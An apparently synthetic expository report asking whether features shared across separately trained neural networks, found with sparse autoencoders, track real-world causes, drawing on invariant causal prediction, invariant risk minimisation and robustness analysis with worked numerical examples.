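# Does agreement between differently trained models show that a feature is causally meaningful?

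## What does it mean for models to share a feature, and for a feature to be causal?

Neural networks trained separately often represent some of the same things. Two image classifiers that started from different random numbers will usually both contain edge detectors, and researchers have reported matches between networks that have much less in common. Such matches could be useful to interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, because a feature that several models learn independently may reflect how the world works rather than a quirk of one training run. Whether that inference holds depends on what "the same feature" and "causal" mean, and researchers use both terms in several ways.

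Suppose a classifier labels photographs of animals, and nearly all the otter photographs show the animal in or beside water. The classifier can identify otters by their body shape or by the water around them, and either method scores well on these photographs. Accuracy therefore does not show which method a given model uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the true labelling process.

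### Features and how to extract them

A network processes a photograph in layers, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit (or neuron). A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these activations. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature, but more often a direction does. If h is the vector of activations and φ is a direction in the same space, the projection φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this linear picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Single units represent features poorly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features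 have to share units.

Some definitions of a feature already include causality. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something causally relevant to its concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the objects of interest in causal representation learning are the hidden factors that generated the data. Either definition would settle this report's question in advance, so the definition that assumes less is safer.

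Models can differ in architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), training objective (what the model is trained to do, such as name the animal in an image or predict the next word) and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). They can also differ only in seed, the random starting point of the training run, which makes them about as closely related as two models can be without being copies.

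Directions do not come with labels, so researchers need a tool to find them. A common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first:

z = σ(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder E, followed by the nonlinear function σ, turns h into a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder D then multiplies each of its columns by the matching entry in z and adds up the results to give an approximation ĥ. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while a penalty, or a hard limit on the number of non-zero entries, keeps z sparse. Each column of D is a direction, which together with its entry in z forms one candidate feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used dictionaries of 16,384 columns, with 64 active at a time, on one layer of the language model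 GPT-2.

### Pairing the features of two models

Suppose two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model. A researcher computes the cosine between every column of the first dictionary and every column of the second (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Pairs above some threshold count as shared, and *FaithfulSAE* (2025) follows earlier work in calling the rest "orphan" features. Gerasimov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter and requires the cosines for both the encoder and decoder directions to exceed the threshold.

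Such cosines mean nothing between different models, because one model's twelfth axis has no relation to the other's. Comparing the models requires running both on the same photographs, or on photographs and their captions, and correlating the activations. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this with the units of image classifiers that differed only in random seed. Some units had near-perfect counterparts, while the best match for others had a correlation of around 0.3.

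They also saw that one-to-one pairing can mislead. If one network covers human faces with six units and another uses five, the sixth unit ends up with an almost unrelated partner. The alternative is to let several features share a counterpart, though the choice may make little difference in practice. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared the two methods and found that their scores correlated at 0.978, with only slightly higher scores when features could share counterparts.

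### Five kinds of agreement

A match can mean quite different things, depending on what has to coincide:

- Same unit: one unit in each model responds to the same inputs. The order of the units is free to differ.
- Same direction: a direction in one model, perhaps spread over many units, has a single counterpart direction in the other.
- Same subspace: a group of directions in one model carries the same information as a group in the other, although the members do not pair off. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) counts this as essentially the same representation, because an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) follows the activations anyway and can absorb the difference.
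- Same pattern of similarities: photographs that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other. This compares two tables of distances or similarities between inputs, and no feature needs a partner.
- Same usable function: the rest of the network can do the same thing with either version, or removing either version changes the output in the same way.

The list runs only roughly from strict to loose. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) sort measures by the differences they ignore: reorderings of units, then rotations, then any invertible linear map. A perfect match of all the distances between inputs is strict by that standard, because it makes one layer a rotation of the other, up to a shift or reflection. But real scores are imperfect and summarise a whole layer, so a particular feature may have no counterpart even when the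 score is high. The loosest standard, which allows any invertible linear map, counts any two full-rank layers as equivalent when they have more units than there are test inputs.

The looser kinds of sharing can hold while the strictest fails, as in this small example. Model A has one unit for an otter's body and one for water, with activations b and w that are each 1 when the thing is present and 0 otherwise. Model B also has two units, with activations (b + w)/√2 and (b − w)/√2.

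| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Otter in a river | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Otter on grass | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Empty river | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

No unit in B represents the body alone, so unit matching fails. Yet the distances between photographs are identical in the two models (the two otters are 1 apart in both). A later layer can also recover b from B by adding the two units and dividing by √2.

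Real SAEs can learn much the same subspace without learning the same individual directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. Some features reappeared in almost none of the other runs, yet as a group these features spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace from run to run.

Function can come apart from direction too. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two SAE features can point in exactly the same direction and never fire on the same input, or fire in lockstep along perpendicular directions. Where the path from the activations to the output is linear, they showed that the similarity of two features' effects is a product:

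similarity of effect = (degree to which they fire together) × (cosine between their pushes on the output)

A high cosine between dictionary columns guarantees neither factor. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends that matching studies report both how many pairs reach a high cosine and how many pass a test of output effects. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the share of pairs that passed the test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

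### Two senses of "causal"

A variable is a cause in the world if changing it would change the outcome in the process that generated the data. For the otter photographs, the outcome is the label a person gives the finished picture. In this sense, body shape is a cause of the label, because the person would write "duck" if the picture were edited to give the animal a duck's body. Water is not a cause, because the person would still write "otter" if the river were replaced with a car park.

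An internal feature is a cause in the model if changing it changes the model's output. Whether the water feature is such a cause depends only on the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew a similar distinction for methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) states that the causal structure of a model has, a priori, nothing to do with the causal structure among the variables in the world.

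A feature can be causal in one sense but not the other. If a classifier relies on water, then water is a cause in the model but not in the world. *FADO* (2026) uses five small data-generating processes to show that the features that help a model predict an outcome can differ from those that would change the outcome if manipulated. A classifier may also represent body shape without using it. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar case in BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier can recover parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT's language modelling barely suffered.

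An intervention on activations tests only the second sense, because it changes the model's computation and not the river, the otter or the person who wrote the label. The researcher runs the model on a photograph, overwrites part of one layer, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The overwrite may set a feature to zero (ablation), add more of a direction (steering) or copy in values from a different input (patching). If setting the water feature to zero lowers the "otter" score, then the feature is a cause of that score in that model, on the photographs tested.

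Even within the model, an intervention can change behaviour as predicted without identifying the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the expected direction changed the behaviour as predicted, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace changed it in the same way. The experiment therefore did not single out the expected direction as the mechanism. Such overreading seems common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. Attribution scores, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, are even weaker evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that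 no standard method of this type yields causal effects in the world without strong extra assumptions.

A feature may also track something real, such as the water in the photograph, without causing the label. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) separates features that cause an object's presence in a scene from features that its presence causes. In this sense, asphalt is a cause of cars, while wheels and a shadow are effects of them. Likewise, the river would help cause the otter's presence, and the otter's body would be an effect of that presence. This is compatible with the apparently opposite verdict above because the outcome here is the animal's presence rather than the label on a finished picture. The term "causal feature" therefore has a definite meaning only once the outcome is specified.

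### Where artefacts come from

An artefact is a feature that exists because of the dataset, the learner or the measuring tool, and not because of the causal structure of what the model is supposed to capture. Chance can also produce a match between models, which is a fourth kind of artefact.

Water is an example of the dataset case. Photographers find otters at rivers, so water predicts the otter label. The water feature may detect water very well, but it is evidence for otters because of where the photographs were taken. If it no longer predicts the label when conditions change, for example when otters are in a dry enclosure, it is a shortcut.

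The learner's architecture and training procedure make some solutions easier to reach than others. A network whose units each cover only a small patch of the picture will represent fur and ripples more readily than a whole outline. Joshi and colleagues note that, for such reasons, the process implicit in a trained model can differ from the true one.

The features an SAE finds can reflect the SAE itself as well as the model. An SAE returns a sparse dictionary whatever its input, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs on randomly initialised language models still produced features with plausible explanations. The SAE's sparsity objective also causes a subtler problem, absorption, which Barez and colleagues describe. For example, a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

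Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each form about 268 million pairs, so a few may look alike by chance, especially when researchers compute the correlations from a small set of inputs. To guard against this, they compare their results with a null baseline, which is the agreement they find in shuffled data or untrained models.

### The claim under test

An SAE can return thousands or even millions of features from one model, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of them may be non-causal or illusory. Checking them by intervention takes many experiments and much human judgement, and would not test causes in the world. Counting how many other models have a matching feature takes little more than a shared set of inputs, which makes agreement an appealing filter. A filter that worked would also help findings generalize, because an explanation built on features that most models share is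 more likely to apply to the next model. The invariance principle of causal inference provides a theoretical motive as well, since it holds that an outcome keeps the same relation to its direct causes across settings that don't change the mechanism producing it.

Some features have counterparts, beyond the null baseline, in most of a panel of separately trained models that differ in architecture, objective or data. The claim is that such a feature is more likely to track a cause in the world than an equally predictive feature that only one of the models has.

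The claim compares "equally predictive" features because models may share a feature, such as water, simply because it is useful for prediction. It also specifies causes "in the world" because a careful intervention on a single model can test whether a feature is causal in that model. If the claim is right, more models in the panel should have a feature for body shape than for water. However, every model trained on those photographs could have learned to use water.

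## Why does stability across environments point to causes?

Photographs from a single source cannot show that water is irrelevant to the otter label, because water and otters nearly always appear together in that source. Suppose a second batch comes from zoos, where many otters sit on dry concrete. Water now predicts the label much less well, while body shape predicts it as well as before. By the invariance principle, an outcome's relation to its direct causes is stable in this way across environments (here, the two sources of photographs), as long as the environments don't change the mechanism that produces the outcome.

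Economists discussed this property in the 1940s and called it autonomy. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a method for finding causes, which searches the data for relations that stay the same across environments and treats them as candidates for causal ones. The method reverses the original principle by inferring causation from stability. Most of the difficulties below arise because stability does not guarantee that a relation is causal.

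### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

Y := f(direct causes of Y, noise)

The sign := marks an assignment, so changing a direct cause changes Y, but intervening on Y does not change its causes. Y's descendants are the variables it influences, directly or through other variables.

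An intervention changes one or more of these equations. It may fix a variable at a chosen value, or merely shift or rescale its noise. Environments differ in which interventions are in force, and nobody needs to have carried them out on purpose. A different country or season will do if it changes the right equations. (Whether a separately trained model changes anything in this sense is far from obvious.)

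If X causes Y, an intervention on X changes how often each value of X occurs, p(x), but not how Y responds to X, p(y|x). *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) links invariance to this independence between p(x) and p(y|x). The reverse relation, p(x|y), depends on both, so it generally shifts when either does.

### Invariant causal prediction

The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction (ICP), starts from an outcome Y and some measured predictors:

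1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty one, test whether Y depends on S in the same way in all environments.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report the intersection, meaning only the predictors that appear in all of the kept subsets.

In the linear version, a subset passes if one equation fits every environment:

Y = μ + γ·X_S + ε

The intercept μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of the predictors in S. A quick way to test this is to fit one regression to the pooled data and check whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

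Write S* for the true set of direct causes, Ŝ for the reported set, and α for the rate at which the test wrongly rejects a subset that should pass. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because S* passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the kept subsets cannot contain anything outside S*. Only the test of S* matters to this argument, so testing thousands of other subsets does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so ICP can still miss causes or return an empty set.

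The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Each environment supplies independent samples of the same variables, and the division into environments does not depend on Y or on anything Y influences.
- No environment changes Y's own equation, neither the function nor the noise.
- The noise in Y is independent of Y's measured causes. This excludes a hidden variable that influences both. Other hidden causes of Y are harmless if the environments leave them alone.
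- Y is not part of a feedback loop.
- The equation for Y has the form that the test presupposes (linear with Gaussian noise, in the simplest case), and the test's error rate really is at most α.

The researcher does not have to know which variables each environment changed, but recovering all the causes, rather than some of them, requires enough variety among the environments. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear Gaussian models, a separate intervention on every variable other than Y is sufficient. One extra environment that randomly disturbs the noise of all those variables at once is also sufficient.

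ICP was also tested on yeast, where experiments can check its answers. The data recorded the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains formed the other, except for the strains held out to check the answers. ICP returned eight checkable pairs of genes, and in six of them deleting the supposed cause did change the activity of the target. Random guessing would succeed about 9% of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight right. But eight pairs is a small sample, and a looser requirement for how well the model had to fit gave nine correct out of 21.

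A second application, to 4,739 American school pupils, shows how conservative the intersection is. The environments were pupils living near a four-year college and pupils living further away, and the outcome was whether they later earned a bachelor's degree. Of 8,192 subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree had effects that were clearly non-zero across all 1,565.

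### A worked example

Let X1 be the dose of a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X2 a symptom score. X1 has variance s, Y equals X1 plus noise of variance 1, and X2 equals Y plus noise of variance v. Both s and v are 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y from each subset of X1 and X2, and the variance of Y left unexplained.

| Predictors | Slopes in A | Slopes in B | Unexplained in A | Unexplained in B | Passes? |
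|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 | no |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| X2 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 0.67 | 2.22 | no |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |

Only {X1} passes, so ICP identifies the dose as a direct cause. Choosing the subset by predictive accuracy would have wrongly selected both predictors, since together they leave the least variance unexplained in both environments. The rule from A, 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, has an error variance of 1.25 in B, while X1 alone still gives 1. In a third environment where the symptom noise had variance 100, the error variance of A's rule would exceed 25.

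Now let A and B be identical. Every slope and every variance agrees, so all four subsets pass. One of them is the empty set, the intersection is therefore empty, and the researcher learns nothing about causes however many patients there are. Changing just one of s and v gives results in between:

| What differs between A and B | Subsets that pass | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| s and v | {X1} | {X1} |
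| s only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| v only | none (empty set), {X1} | empty |
| nothing | all four | empty |

When only v differs, the severity of illness has the same distribution in both environments, so a prediction that uses no variables is already stable. When only s differs, the symptom's relation to the illness stays the same, so a stable subset can include both the dose and the symptom.

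*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose the environments make every subset that contains a descendant of Y fail the test, and also every subset that lacks one of Y's direct causes. Then the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no descendants. The two middle rows of the table each break one of these conditions. Even when both hold, the set of direct causes is only the smallest subset that passes. It still passes if we add any measured variable that is neither a cause nor a descendant of Y, such as the colour of the patient's front door. In simulations with eight predictors, the test accepted these larger subsets between 92% and 100% of the time. Belonging to some stable set is therefore very weak evidence that a variable is a cause. ICP gets its guarantee by requiring a variable to belong to every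 stable set.

### Stable relations that are not causal

The symptom in the "s only" row is a stable effect of the outcome. ICP still leaves it out, but a method that selects the most accurate stable predictor would use it, because adding X2 halves the unexplained variance.

Shortcuts cause the same problem if the environments never vary them. Suppose the zoo keeps its otters in pools, and water appears with otters and with other animals exactly as often as in the wild. Water then predicts the label equally well in both batches. ICP would return no features, because {body shape} and {water} both pass and have no member in common, but a method that kept every stable predictor would keep water.

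ICP can give a wrong answer when there is a hidden common cause. For example, air pressure affects both the weather and the needle of a barometer. Suppose pressure has variance 1 in one season and 4 in another, storminess equals pressure plus noise of variance 1, and the barometer reading equals pressure plus noise of variance 0.01. If nobody records the pressure, the slope of storminess on the reading is 0.990 in one season and 0.998 in the other, and the unexplained variance is 1.01 in both. A test would need well over 100,000 readings per season to detect the difference reliably. The empty set of predictors fails the invariance test because the variance of storminess rises from 2 to 5. ICP would therefore identify the barometer as a direct cause of storms. The error arises because the environments act on a hidden cause of storminess, which ICP's assumptions forbid. Adding an environment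 in which someone moved the needle by hand would quickly reveal the mistake.

Peters and colleagues show that hidden variables usually do limited damage. As long as no dependence cancels out by coincidence, the population version of the intersection contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. But that result assumes perfect tests, and the barometer ends up in the intersection because real tests have finite data. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a published comment on the method, raises the practical worry that it is hard to tell from the data at hand whether to trust the output of any causal discovery procedure.

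### From measured variables to learned features

ICP needs predictors that mean something individually, and a pixel does not. The number of subsets also doubles with every added predictor. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn the features and their stability together. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a network Φ turns the image into features and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total error, subject to a constraint:

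minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e. If Φ includes the water, the best classifier relies on it more for river photographs than for zoo photographs, so no single w is best for both. One classifier can be best for both if Φ discards the water.

For the usual measures of error, the constraint requires the average of Y given the features to be the same in every environment. ICP requires the whole distribution to be the same, which is sometimes too strict. In the leading example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP would reject even the true cause. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) extends the idea from averages to quantiles, because averages alone don't fully describe a causal relation.

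The constraint is hard to enforce because it puts one optimisation inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's prediction by a dummy number w fixed at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty grows. The number λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy.

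IRM does not have ICP's guarantee. It selects the most accurate stable predictor and takes no intersection, so it can use a feature that is a stable effect of the outcome. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM using a model in which the label generates all the features, including the "invariant" ones. The paper points out that the arrow between the label and the invariant features could also run the other way, and that the data do not determine its direction.

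### How many environments does IRM need?

Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a sharp answer for the linear case. Suppose the image depends on d background features whose relation to the label changes between environments. In environment e they have mean μₑ for one label and −μₑ for the other, with variance σₑ². Combine them into a weighted sum with weights p, where p has length 1. The best coefficient on this sum is

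2(p·μₑ)/σₑ²

The IRM constraint only requires this to be the same number in every environment. That gives one linear equation per environment and d weights to choose, so a solution generally exists unless there are more environments than background features. The resulting sum contains only background features but looks invariant, and IRM's objective favors including it because it also improves the predictions. Two environments and two background features are enough for IRM to fail, and with a hundred such features it needs at least 101 environments.

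The problem is worse for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the background on inputs close to the training environments and uses it everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty in training, but its accuracy is close to zero in an environment where the background correlations reverse. Preventing this requires training environments that cover nearly the whole range of possible ones, and then ordinary training should do about as well. The positive theorem from Arjovsky and colleagues does not apply here because, according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), it covers only linear features and linear classifiers, given sufficiently diverse environments.

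Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a different failure in a problem with only two binary inputs. The problem simplifies a test that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to show IRM working, in which a classifier sorts handwritten digits into low and high and can use the digit's colour as a shortcut. In the original test, the digit's shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while colour disagrees 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. A classifier trained the ordinary way follows colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time once the relation between colour and label flips. A classifier trained with IRM follows shape, and its error rate stays at 25%.

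Kamath and colleagues then made shape the better clue. It disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees 20% or 25% of the time in training, depending on the environment. When colour disagrees 90% of the time in the test environment, the truly invariant predictor has an error (half the squared difference) of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the idealised form of IRMv1, with unlimited data and an infinite λ. Adding any number of training environments in which colour disagrees less than 28% of the time changes nothing.

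This failure comes from the dummy multiplier, which checks only one equation per environment, that the average of (prediction − Y) × prediction is zero. Some predictors that use both shape and colour satisfy it in all these environments. The full form of IRM checks each feature value separately, and for this problem any two distinct environments suffice. Kamath and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which even infinitely many training environments are not enough, because a relation that holds throughout the training range breaks down outside it. When they trained networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training, not worse.

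### Replies and newer results

Some of the replies change the objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. On one version of the coloured digits, the twin's test error was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.73 for ordinary training. Both invariance methods were trained in two ways, and the figures given are their better results. A predictor told what to ignore had a test error of 0.24.

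In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) return to choosing among named variables, but with neural networks. One network predicts Y from a subset of the variables. Opposing networks, one per environment, receive only that same subset and are trained to predict the first network's errors. If any of them succeeds, training penalises the first network, which pushes it towards subsets whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. Two environments can be enough, provided they differ in the right ways. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues, because a method that must either keep or drop each variable cannot blend several unstable ones into a sum that looks stable. When the interventions are too limited to reveal the direct causes, the method recovers a different set, which Gu and colleagues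 call "pragmatic direct causes".

More environments help in simulations with named variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) found that they made it possible to recover the causes perfectly from considerably smaller samples. But the variety of environments matters more than their number. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), adding an environment that reversed every spurious relation helped far more than adding a copy of an existing one. Three environments with 25 observations each, including one reversed environment, gave better results than two identical environments with 50 each. In some settings, the method eventually recovered the right variables even from identical environments. A test of invariance alone could not do this, so the method must have relied on other assumptions.

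Tests of stability can become unreliable when environments are very different. If one clinic sees only low doses and another only high doses, there are few comparable patients, and a test can mistake the difference in dose for a difference in how the illness responds. Patel measured how often several tests rejected the true set of causes when the intended rate was 5%. In the linear case, two natural designs rejected it 49% and 100% of the time, while the design Patel adopted stayed between 6% and 9% across three kinds of mechanism. These errors matter because ICP's guarantee holds only when the true set passes. With 1,000 predictors, four true causes and a sample size of 1,000, the intersection contained an average of 0.38 false causes over eight runs. At a sample size of 2,000 it contained none, while an ordinary sparse regression on the pooled data selected six per run.

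## Can separately trained models play the part of environments?

Researchers who study a network's features seldom have a second batch of photographs in which water and otters come apart. They often do have several networks, and anyone who trusts a feature because many networks share it is in effect treating each network as another environment. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The feature has counterparts in most of a panel of separately trained models, beyond the null baseline.
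2. Training another model changes conditions in the way that another environment does.
3. An artefact would not survive all these changes, so a feature that does survive keeps the same relation to the outcome throughout.
4. A relation that stays the same across environments is causal.
5. Therefore the feature tracks a cause in the world.

Premise 1 can be checked by measurement. Premise 4 is too strong even for real environments, since a symptom can be as stable across them as a cause. The argument is weakest at premises 2 and 3, which assume that a new model can serve as a new environment.

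### What a new model changes

A new seed or architecture changes only the learner, whereas a new environment changes how the images and labels are produced, as when a zoo keeps its otters on concrete.

Models trained on one dataset are therefore repeated readings of one environment. Twenty people who read the same barometer will agree even if it is badly calibrated. Training each model on a different random half of the photographs doesn't help, because water accompanies the otters about equally often in both halves. We can't learn anything about causes by comparing the two halves, just as we couldn't by comparing the identical environments in the toxin example.

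Repeated training averages out the chance effects of a single run. If all twenty seeds produce a water feature, this dataset and training procedure dependably produce one. That finding is only about the dataset and the procedure.

Premise 3 also assumes that a feature shared by both models has a stable relation to the label. Suppose one network learns from the river photographs and another from the zoo photographs. Both may well contain a water feature, because water helps to identify ducks and fish in either place, even though water's relation to the otter label has changed. Invariant causal prediction would reject water because it tests that relation, whereas counting matching features would keep it. A researcher could fix this by checking whether each shared feature predicts the label in the same way in both batches of photographs. But then the two batches are the environments, and a single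 network could have supplied the feature.

What a panel can reveal depends on how its members differ:

| What differs | Artefacts it can expose | Artefacts it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Accidents of one training run | Shortcuts in the data, habits of the architecture and objective, products of the measuring tool |
| Architecture | Features that one arrangement of layers favours, such as fur texture in networks that see small patches | Shortcuts that any architecture can learn, habits common to all the architectures |
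| Objective | Features that help with only one training task | Regularities in the pictures themselves, such as water around otters |
| Dataset | Shortcuts peculiar to one source | Shortcuts common to all the sources, habits of the learner |
| Modality | Traces of the recording medium, such as lens blur or a watermark | Habits of the people who supply both kinds of data: captions mention the river too |
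| Measuring tool | Products of one extraction method, such as absorption in SAEs | Everything the network itself got from its data and training |

Only a change of dataset or modality brings in new data, and new data does not have to come from a new environment. For example, two websites that collect holiday photographs may show otters in water equally often.

Large training sets already mix many sources, but ordinary training doesn't test whether a feature is invariant across them. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Each training step calculates how the network's weights should change to improve the result on each example, then averages those changes. A change that helps with one source and does nothing for the others still contributes to the average. The paper compares this to a logical OR, since a pattern can be learned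 even if it is useful in only one source.

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and wrote them out by hand in the other. A student who uses both books can learn to follow the arrows in the first and read the handwriting in the second, without ever learning chess. A student with only the second book would never have learned about arrows. They replace the OR of ordinary averaging with something closer to an AND, by blocking any change to a weight unless enough of the sources would move it in the same direction. If the sources contain only random patterns, adding sources shrinks the changes exponentially under this rule, and much more slowly under ordinary averaging.

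Separately trained models could stand in for environments, but only if they learn from different sources that don't share a shortcut. In the chess example, if we train one model on each book and keep only what both models learned, the overlap will include neither the arrows nor the handwriting. But if we train both models on both books, they can agree on both shortcuts.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, make a more ambitious case for agreement. They start from the finding that image networks predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, although brains and networks differ in material, history and method of learning. They argue that relying on a shortcut takes more storage as conditions vary. A learner that uses water to recognise otters has to store an exception whenever it meets a dry otter, so the storage it needs grows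 roughly in proportion to the number of such changes. Using body shape takes more storage at first, but that requirement is met only once. After enough changes, body shape therefore becomes the more efficient solution for any learner with limited resources.

Within a single environment there are no exceptions to account for, so this argument also depends on varied data. Dittrich and Kinne also require that the changes be rich in interventions and that the world consist of roughly separate mechanisms before they equate stable features with causal ones. They take seriously the possibility that shared image statistics, tasks and architectures might explain the agreement instead. To decide between the two explanations, they propose varying only the range of changes a network experiences, with the data and architecture fixed, and measuring whether its match to the brain improves.

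### Robustness analysis

Much of the debate in philosophy of science about agreement between models goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Models of animal populations have to be simplified, and it is often unclear whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but are simplified in different ways. If the models still give similar results, then in Levins's words "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and the result is called "robust".

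One of his robust results is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with a few discrete habitats, another with a continuum of them, and a third that included simple genetics. The third mattered because the other two ignored genetics.

His example of a fragile result is more instructive for neural networks. In the standard equation for population growth, a higher growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist had found the same result in a quite different model, with many predator and prey species and no upper limit on population. But Levins traced both results to a shared quirk. In both models, the growth rate also controls how fast an overgrown population crashes. Nobody had intended this, and it may not be true of real animals. Even in the simpler model, adding deaths from outside predators can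 reverse the result.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, generalised the idea to instruments, experiments and the senses, and explained why agreement should count. If each of m methods goes wrong with probability p, and they go wrong independently, the probability that all of them are wrong together is

pᵐ

Five independent methods that each fail 30% of the time all fail together about once in 400 tries. Wimsatt warned that people who wrongly presume independence on weak evidence get "illusory robustness", which he thought explained a broad class of bad inferences in science.

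### How shared errors weaken the evidence

A toy calculation illustrates how much depends on independence. Suppose each model learns a causal feature with probability 0.8 and an artefact with probability 0.3, independently of the other models. Five models then all learn the causal feature with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the artefact with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. Agreement among all five is therefore about 135 times as likely for a causal feature as for an artefact. If one feature in ten is causal, a feature that all five share has a 94% chance of being causal.

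Now let one artefact in five be a shortcut that every model learns with probability 0.9. The probability that all n models have an artefact becomes

0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ

The table shows how strongly unanimous agreement favours "causal" in each case. A ratio below 1 favours "artefact".

| Number of models | No shared shortcuts | One artefact in five is a shared shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
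| 3 | 19 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 135 | 2.7 |
| 10 | about 18,000 | 1.5 |
| 20 | about 330 million | 0.47 |

When models share shortcuts, the evidence from their agreement is strongest with three models. Three models eliminate most ordinary artefacts, leaving mainly shortcuts. The evidence then weakens because each further model is more likely to contain the shortcut than the cause. From fourteen models on, unanimous agreement is evidence that the feature is not causal. With five models, shared shortcuts reduce the chance that the feature is causal from 94% to 23%.

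Requiring a feature to appear in every model is strict, since even a causal feature is missing from one model in five. If a feature has to appear in at least eleven of twenty models, the ratio is 4.7. No panel size or threshold can raise it above 5, because as long as models learn shortcuts at least as readily as causes, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the share of shortcuts among the artefacts.

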